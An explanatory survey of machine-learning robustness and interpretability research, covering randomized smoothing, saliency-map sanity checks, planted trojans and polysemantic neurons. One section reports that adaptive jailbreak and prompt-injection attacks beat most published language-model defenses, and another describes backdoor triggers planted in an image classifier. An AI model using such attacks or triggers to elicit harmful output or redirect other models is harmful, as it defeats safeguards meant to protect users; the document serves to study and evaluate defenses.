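Randomized smoothing made certification possible on full-resolution ImageNet by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee it can give without further assumptions about the network. If noise with standard deviation σ produces the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an L2 distance below R can alter the result:

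R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. If the network is more consistent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

The guarantee holds for any network, however large, because an attacker who shifts the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with σ, the old and new sets of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much.

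Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. This is a small radius. An attacker limited to it could change one color value by half its range, or all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by about 0.33/255 each. The usual attack budget for ImageNet, 4/255 per value, allows an L2 distance of up to about 6.

Better image generators later improved the results. A network trained on clean images makes many mistakes on noisy ones, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, first removed most of the noise with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.5% at a radius of 2. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods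 were still ahead on ImageNet, though its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

Adding more noise lets smoothing certify images at larger radii, but it certifies fewer at small ones. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), noise of σ = 0.25 certified 57% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at a radius of 1. Increasing σ to 1 certified 19% at the larger radius but only 32% at the smaller one. Sun and colleagues reduced this tradeoff by predicting a suitable noise level for each image. Certification remains slow, at about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies. Smoothing also estimates probabilities from samples, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which Sun and colleagues set at 0.1%.

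### The same mistake with language models

Defenses for language models have also failed under stronger attacks, as image defenses did, without any move from a small dataset to a large one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attempts to elicit harmful output or to plant malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

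Many researchers had tested their defenses on fixed sets of public attacks. A defense can pass such a test by blocking those particular attacks, so a good score is weak evidence that it blocks new ones. Others had used general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power and without adapting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider such testing worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Their attack success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because they tested each one under conditions close to those in its original paper.

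Better evaluation will be difficult. As Rando and colleagues explain, an image attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within ε, but harmful text has no formal definition and attackers can write anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge harm, and a defense that filters outputs in a similar way may miss the same harmful outputs as the judge. Automated search also works poorly on text, so the strongest attacks often come from human experts, whose work is expensive to repeat. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

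Rando and colleagues present the opposing view that research looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even when harm is hard to measure. But they recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems to make scientific progress, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones.

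### How much the dataset explains

Proofs and attacks together can separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of weak testing. A proof sets a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy and an attack sets an upper limit. Melis and colleagues report both for seven-layer networks that they trained with the same method:

| Dataset | Budget per pixel value | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
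|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 (about 0.004) | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The MNIST network's true robust accuracy is at least 57 points higher than the CIFAR-10 network's, even though the attacker's budget on MNIST is about ten times as large. No stronger attack could remove that difference. Part of it comes from ordinary errors, since the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered photographs. But among the unaltered images that each network classifies correctly, about 95% of the digits are provably safe, compared with two thirds of the photographs.

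The dataset therefore greatly affects how much protection a sound defense gives. But it can't explain why other defenses fell to zero accuracy on the same photographs their inventors had used to report success. Those defenses had seemed to work because they were weakly tested, and the same thing happened with digits. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment on MNIST by Gu and Rigazio, in which a network that cleaned up the digits stopped attackers who didn't know about it, but the combined system was easier to fool than the classifier alone when the attacker did know. The guided denoiser failed in much the same way on ImageNet four years later.

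The number of pixels is a poor explanation for the dataset effect. With diffusion-based smoothing, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5 but at most 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet images have about 49 times as many pixel values. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can tolerate more noise before its content becomes unrecognizable. The comparison favors ImageNet, however, because an attacker who spreads a change of the same L2 size over a larger image changes each value less.

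## What did the sanity checks show about saliency maps?

Saliency maps score pixels by importance, and people had judged them largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about what the images show.

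### Five ways to score a pixel

Let S(x) be the score that a classifier gives one label for image x. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how fast that score rises as each pixel gets brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication):

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

Integrated gradients uses a whole series of images:

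E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here x̄ is a baseline, usually a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to x, and the integral averages the gradient along that path.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the network computes S = 6·min(x₁, 0.5) + 2x₂. For the image (1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 1 = 4. With a black baseline, the three methods give these maps:

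| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 |

The first pixel supplies 3 of the 4 points, but its gradient is zero because making it brighter than 0.5 has no further effect. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, known as saturation. As the image fades in from black, the first pixel's gradient is 6 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 3. The two pixels' scores add up to 4, the difference between the output for this image and the output for a black one. Both methods give correct answers, but the gradient describes the effect of a small change to the image, while integrated gradients divides the 4 points between the pixels.

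Guided Backprop modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero at each neuron as the calculation runs backwards from the output layer to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid that records where in the image a pattern occurs. It averages the gradient over each grid, adds up the grids using these averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to get finer detail.

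The correct saliency scores for a real photograph aren't known. Some researchers had tested maps by covering the highest-scoring regions and checking whether the network's output fell, but Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal often guided the design of new methods. Guided Backprop did well by that standard because it draws crisp outlines, while a plain gradient looks noisy.

### Random weights and random labels

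Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and two much smaller architectures, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained each small architecture on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

The main version of the weight test randomized the output layer, then the layer below it, and so on until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. Another version randomized a single layer and kept the rest as trained. If a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomized.

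They compared the old and new maps in four ways:

- rank correlation of the pixel scores, which is high when both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance
- the same correlation after removing the plus and minus signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch
- a correlation based on the direction of the edges in each map

As a check, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.005 of zero.

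For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its saliency maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The paper ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

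| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

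Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks, and that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. On a photograph of a bird, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the unsigned correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird, because both methods multiply by the image. A black MNIST pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the background stays blank and the digit shows up whatever the network has learned. In Gupta and Arora (2019), *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, a digit 3 is visible in the maps for every label shown, including "5" and "7".

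Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from the methods that failed. This makes judging by eye risky, because someone who already knows that the picture shows a bird will easily accept the bird's outline as the reason for the label. The researchers also applied Guided Backprop to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The map was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got with random weights.

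### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

Earlier that year, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had worked out the cause in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Consider a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0), and many filters with random weights (a, b). Each filter's total is a × 1 + b × 0 = a, so only filters with a positive a respond. Among those filters, b is as often negative as positive and averages zero, so the average responding filter points in the direction (1, 0), which is the patch itself.

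In a plain gradient, this pattern cancels out and leaves only noise, because the gradient multiplies each responding filter by a weight from the layers above, and random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Guided Backprop sets the negative ones to zero, so nothing cancels. Every patch reappears, and together the patches reproduce the picture, whichever label the map is supposed to explain.

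Nie and colleagues proved this for a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters. Around a thousand color filters, each 3 pixels wide and high, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The filters must be small because larger ones have more weights to average out. In a fully connected network, where every neuron receives the whole image, even 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

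After training, the filters respond to edges and other specific patterns, so the smooth background drops out and the outlines remain, which is probably why people found the maps convincing. But the maps still don't depend much on the label. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient changed a great deal, while the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same.

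### Was this a failure to transfer?

The size of the network or dataset can't explain these failures. Randomizing the weights changed Guided Backprop's maps very little in every network that Adebayo and colleagues tried, from the small ones trained on MNIST to Inception v3. Nie and colleagues found that the type of connection between layers mattered, while adding layers made little difference.

Guided Backprop also had no early success that could fail to transfer, because it had never passed a sound test. Its inventors published it in 2014, and the weight test requires no training, so anyone with an MNIST network could have run that test in the next four years. Nie and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that had already reported how little the maps depended on the label.

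MNIST did distort one result, but unlike with the defenses in the earlier sections, it made the methods look worse. Its black background made integrated gradients and gradient times input look less sensitive to the network's training than they would on a busy photograph.

### What a pass or a fail means

A good method can fail the weight test if the images are too simple. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so an accurate map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and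 only one determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation. Trained filters determine which parts of the picture reappear in the map, so Guided Backprop may show what a network has learned to ignore, even if it can't show why the network assigned one label rather than another. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps that they judged by eye, a practice the sanity checks had called into question.

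A passing score can also be misleading. A useless method that ignores the network and outputs new random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for SSIM in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may account for part of their good result.

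Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the output downwards. The lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can. An accurate map should then leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential when the layers above them are randomized. Their theorem implies that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights above them will make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time.

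This objection explains why maps stay similar halfway through the test, but not why Guided Backprop's maps were still similar at the last step, when every layer was random.

Guided Backprop did better when Binder and colleagues changed the image and left the network alone. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the regions that each map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. It fell further with Guided Backprop's maps than with those from the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that several members of the team had helped to invent, also did better than those three methods. Even a map that merely redraws outlines will highlight regions that matter, because in most ImageNet photographs the sharpest outlines belong to the object named in the label.

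Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the network. They reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. Two of them later joined Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, to repair the test. One new version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, so that a method gains less from being noisy. The other makes no direct comparison between maps. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

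q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. If entropy rises from 2 to 3, q is 0.5. A faithful method should give a clearly positive value of q.

With the entropy version, Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of their 2018 order. But Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods scored poorly, and none was consistently best across networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. In some cases a map of random scores ranked slightly above Grad-CAM. All ten methods' maps changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all ten, including Guided Backprop, passed the yes-or-no check. Whether Guided Backprop passes therefore depends on how much change a researcher requires.

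The new tests aren't reliable enough to settle the ranking. Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test's results stayed steady after harmless changes to the image or network and shifted after disruptive ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the entropy version scored 0.55 to 0.74 and the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69.

Gupta and Arora built a method that passes the sanity checks. They compute gradient times input for every label and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score only if it is the highest that any label gets there, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. They set all other pixels to zero. If the scores are random and there are 1,000 labels, only one or two pixels in a thousand keep their scores, so the map is almost blank. On ImageNet, randomizing any single layer made the map almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed a bird.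 The digit also disappeared from the map of an MNIST network trained on random labels.

That is an improvement, since a blank map fairly describes a network that has learned nothing. But it doesn't prove that a trained network's map is right, which Gupta and Arora again judged by how the maps looked. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Researchers still use the test, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it among its measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

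### Planted bugs

A stronger test is to plant a fault in a network and see whether the map reveals it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet network by mislabeling a small share of its training images. Each trojan made the network produce a particular wrong label when a certain trigger was present. For example, a smiley face pasted anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

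Sixteen saliency methods were tested on the trojans that used a pasted patch. The patch covered about 8% of the picture and was the known cause of the wrong label, so a good map should have highlighted it. Each method was scored by the correlation between its map and the patch's true position. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all.

The maps had an advantage because the test images already contained the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown fault may have no such image. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that construct images of a suspected trigger from scratch. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Even with the best method, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

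Networks usually learn trojans very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But Casper and colleagues caution that 12 trojans are a small sample and that failing this test isn't necessarily strong evidence against a tool.

Casper and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Yona and Greenfeld, who also knew the correct answer and found the maps accurate. Yona and Greenfeld used simpler pictures, so this could be a failure to transfer. But they also judged the maps by eye, while Casper and colleagues scored theirs against the exact position of the patch. Scoring both sets of maps the same way would show which difference mattered.

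### Questions that the scores cannot answer

Some saliency methods give correct answers for simple models and can fail badly for complex ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered a basic question about a model: if one input goes up a little, will the output rise or fall? Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

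- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

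The core of the proof needs only one input. Suppose a model outputs 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a pixel of brightness 0.8. Completeness fixes the pixel's score at 1 − 0 = 1. But at 0.8 the output could be rising, or it could be falling after a peak at 0.6. The score is 1 in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the output is rising or falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because one possible model depends only on this pixel.

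The theorem says that for any rule based on such scores,

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule returns "falling" when the output is falling, and specificity is the probability that it returns "rising" when the output is rising, each measured on the model where it is lowest. No rule can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 for both. The plain gradient does give the correct answer if the change is small enough.

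The problem doesn't arise in a linear model, because its output can't curve between the baseline and the image, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods describe such models correctly. A researcher who tried integrated gradients on a linear toy model would have had good reason to trust it. This is a clearer case of failed transfer than anything in the randomization tests. The failure comes from the model's flexibility, and a little flexibility is enough to cause it. For curves of the form axⁿ − x with a randomly chosen a, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time under fairly mild conditions.

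A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result may understate the usefulness of saliency maps, since it concerns single pixels and people usually look at whole regions. For a precise question like the one tested here, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and observing the results.

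Strongly correlated inputs, such as neighboring pixels, cause a different problem. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that any ranking that puts one input above the other must then change from model to model or be wrong about some of them. The proof was checked in the programming language Lean. The paper works out the details for methods based on decision trees and a form of linear regression, but the basic theorem holds for any type of model. It would therefore apply to language models wherever equally good versions of a model rely on different words that tend to occur together.

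## Why did researchers stop reading single neurons?

Researchers can look inside a network, find out what each neuron responds to, and give it a name such as "dog head" or "curve". By 2024 they had largely given up on this approach, though work from 2026 has reopened the question. They gave up mainly because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as established that most neurons are polysemantic.

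### How to read a neuron

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run a large set of inputs through the network and look for something shared by the ten or twenty that activate the neuron most. If all of these inputs show dogs' heads, the researchers call the neuron a dog-head detector.

Feature visualization creates an image that activates a neuron instead of searching for an existing one. A program calculates how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel got brighter or darker, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. However, real images are better evidence of what the neuron responds to in practice.

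### An early warning and some early successes

Both methods work for any direction in activation space, which led to an early objection. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) replaced the single neuron with a random direction, which mixes all the neurons in the layer. On MNIST, the top images for a random direction shared properties such as a round stroke at the top, just as they did for single neurons. The same was true of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. If every direction looks meaningful, finding a meaning for a neuron is little evidence that the neuron is special. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, so they couldn't tell whether neurons were somewhat more meaningful than random directions.

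Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgment with a score. They collected images in which people had labeled the pixels with more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colors. A neuron in a convolutional network produces an activation for each location in the image, and Bau and colleagues marked the locations where it was in the top 0.5% of its range of responses. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that a concept covered, over the whole dataset:

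IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both areas, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

They used the score to repeat the random-direction test on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They rotated the activation space at random, so that each of the 256 neurons became a mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and the network would give exactly the same outputs if the next layer reversed it. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single neurons were much more meaningful than random directions.

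*Network Dissection* could not show how many neurons had only one meaning, because it kept only the best label for each. A neuron that detected both lamps and wheels would count only as a lamp detector if "lamp" was the better match.

Also in 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found a single neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). When they fixed its value, the model wrote text with the corresponding sentiment.

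The most thorough study of single neurons concerned curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons that fire on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Besides examining the images that activated each detector most, the researchers rotated a picture of a curve and saw one detector gradually stop firing as the next one started. The weights leading into each detector were arranged in a curve, and later neurons used the detectors to build circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. They saw curve detectors in AlexNet and two other image networks too, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

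### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1 also contained the best-known counterexample, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared some subtle property, but feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

Neurons with several meanings make it hard to trace a computation. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggested that networks share neurons between meanings to save space. They called this superposition. They still thought that most neurons could be understood, or if not, that other directions could be.

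Work on language models also cast doubt on reading single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear but misleading pattern.

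To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random selection | 14% | 48% | 38% |

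Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had already found this in image networks. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents a concept.

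Some directions did have a stable meaning. In about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and common words that the researchers checked, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased, in all four datasets. This would almost never happen by chance.

The interpretations failed to carry over between datasets even though the network stayed the same, so network size can't be the reason. The result may also be weaker evidence against reading single neurons than it looks. Applying a step such as max(0, x) to each unit separately encourages features to line up with individual neurons. BERT's 768 numbers are the coordinates of a layer's final output and don't come from units that apply such a step. This difference may be why rotation mattered so much in AlexNet and random directions did so well in BERT.

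According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues used a smaller sample and found that neurons in a small language model each fired on an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns.

### Explaining 307,200 neurons automatically

People can read only a small fraction of a language model's neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4 and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

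1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on "cat" and nowhere else, and GPT-4 explains it as "animals". For the text "a cat met a dog", the actual activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the predictions based on that explanation are 0, 10, 0, 0, 10. The correlation between the two is 0.61. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations would score around 0.

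Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. The neuron may respond to one thing that is hard to describe briefly, or GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would notice. Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but they were also far from perfect.

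Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. They started from a random direction, asked for an explanation, shifted the direction to match the explanation better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the directions found in one layer scored an average of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the search selected them for their scores. Still, the result encouraged the idea that the network's features could be found in directions other than those of single neurons.

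The harshest result came from a much smaller model, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained for *Towards Monosemanticity*. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To test typical neurons, one of the researchers scored a random mix of neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. Each item received 0 to 14 points, based on the researcher's confidence in an explanation of it, how well that explanation fitted its activations and its effects on the output, and how specific the explanation was.

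The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher couldn't even suggest what it represented, while the median autoencoder direction scored 12. This difference was a major reason researchers shifted their attention from neurons to learned dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues made their test harder than earlier ones by taking examples from the whole range of a neuron's activations, because many neurons that seem to have one meaning at the top of the range have several lower down. Their sample was small, and one member of the team did all the scoring. But when they had the language model Claude explain the neurons and predict their activations, it too did much worse on neurons than on the autoencoder's directions.

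### What makes a neuron fire and what it does

Most of this evidence concerns which inputs make a neuron fire, not how the neuron then affects the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might help the model capitalize the next word or might count sentences. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly would give it the same label in either case.

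The sentiment neuron and the curve detectors are among the few early cases with evidence about both what activates a neuron and what effect it has. Radford and colleagues changed the sentiment neuron's value and observed the text the model then generated, while Olah and colleagues traced how later neurons used the curve detectors' output.

Bills and colleagues did devise a test of a neuron's effects. They replaced its real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far the output moved:

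score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the change in the model's output when it uses the predicted activations, and D(average) is the change when it uses the neuron's average activation everywhere. An explanation scores 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they change it as much as the average does. The test took a lot of compute, so the researchers relied mostly on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

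*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a neuron fired on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its explanation and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations that received GPT-4's highest confidence scores had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

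Bricken and colleagues found a similar weakness in their one-layer model. Claude read an explanation of a neuron and judged which tokens the neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 58% of the time on average for neurons and 74% for the autoencoder's directions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A neuron may have most of its effect on inputs other than the ones that activate it most strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes an experiment that disabled one neuron at a time in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured the change in performance. The researchers had to consider a large fraction of a neuron's inputs to account for most of its impact. Looking only at the twenty images that activate a neuron most strongly would therefore miss much of what it contributes.

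### Are neurons in larger networks harder to read?

Neurons may have several meanings because networks have too few of them. If so, larger networks should be easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this prediction on 767 neurons from nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

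For each neuron, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two other images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, workers were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesized images helped less in every network, even though researchers had spent years refining them.

The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the two newest designs were harder to read. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared networks trained on about a million images with networks of the same design trained on 400 million, and the extra data didn't make them easier to read.

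The 80% score also depended on an easy test, in which the two images were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthesized. The test also doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because a worker who sees both cats and cars among the nine strong examples can still correctly choose a picture of a cat.

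This study looked at scale in practice and didn't isolate the effect of size. The larger networks also had different designs, and the ones trained on 400 million images learned to match pictures with captions instead of labels. A fairer test would widen one design step by step and keep everything else the same.

In language models, Bills and colleagues found that scores fell steeply as the models got larger, with GPT-4 as the explainer throughout. OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain, and larger models usually have more of them. The scores could also have fallen because neurons in larger models respond to subtler things that GPT-4 can't describe in a short sentence, even if each neuron still has only one meaning.

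Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the median neuron already couldn't be interpreted in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Many neurons still had several meanings when Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that features could not overlap across neurons.

They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A to D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must choose among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on two features.

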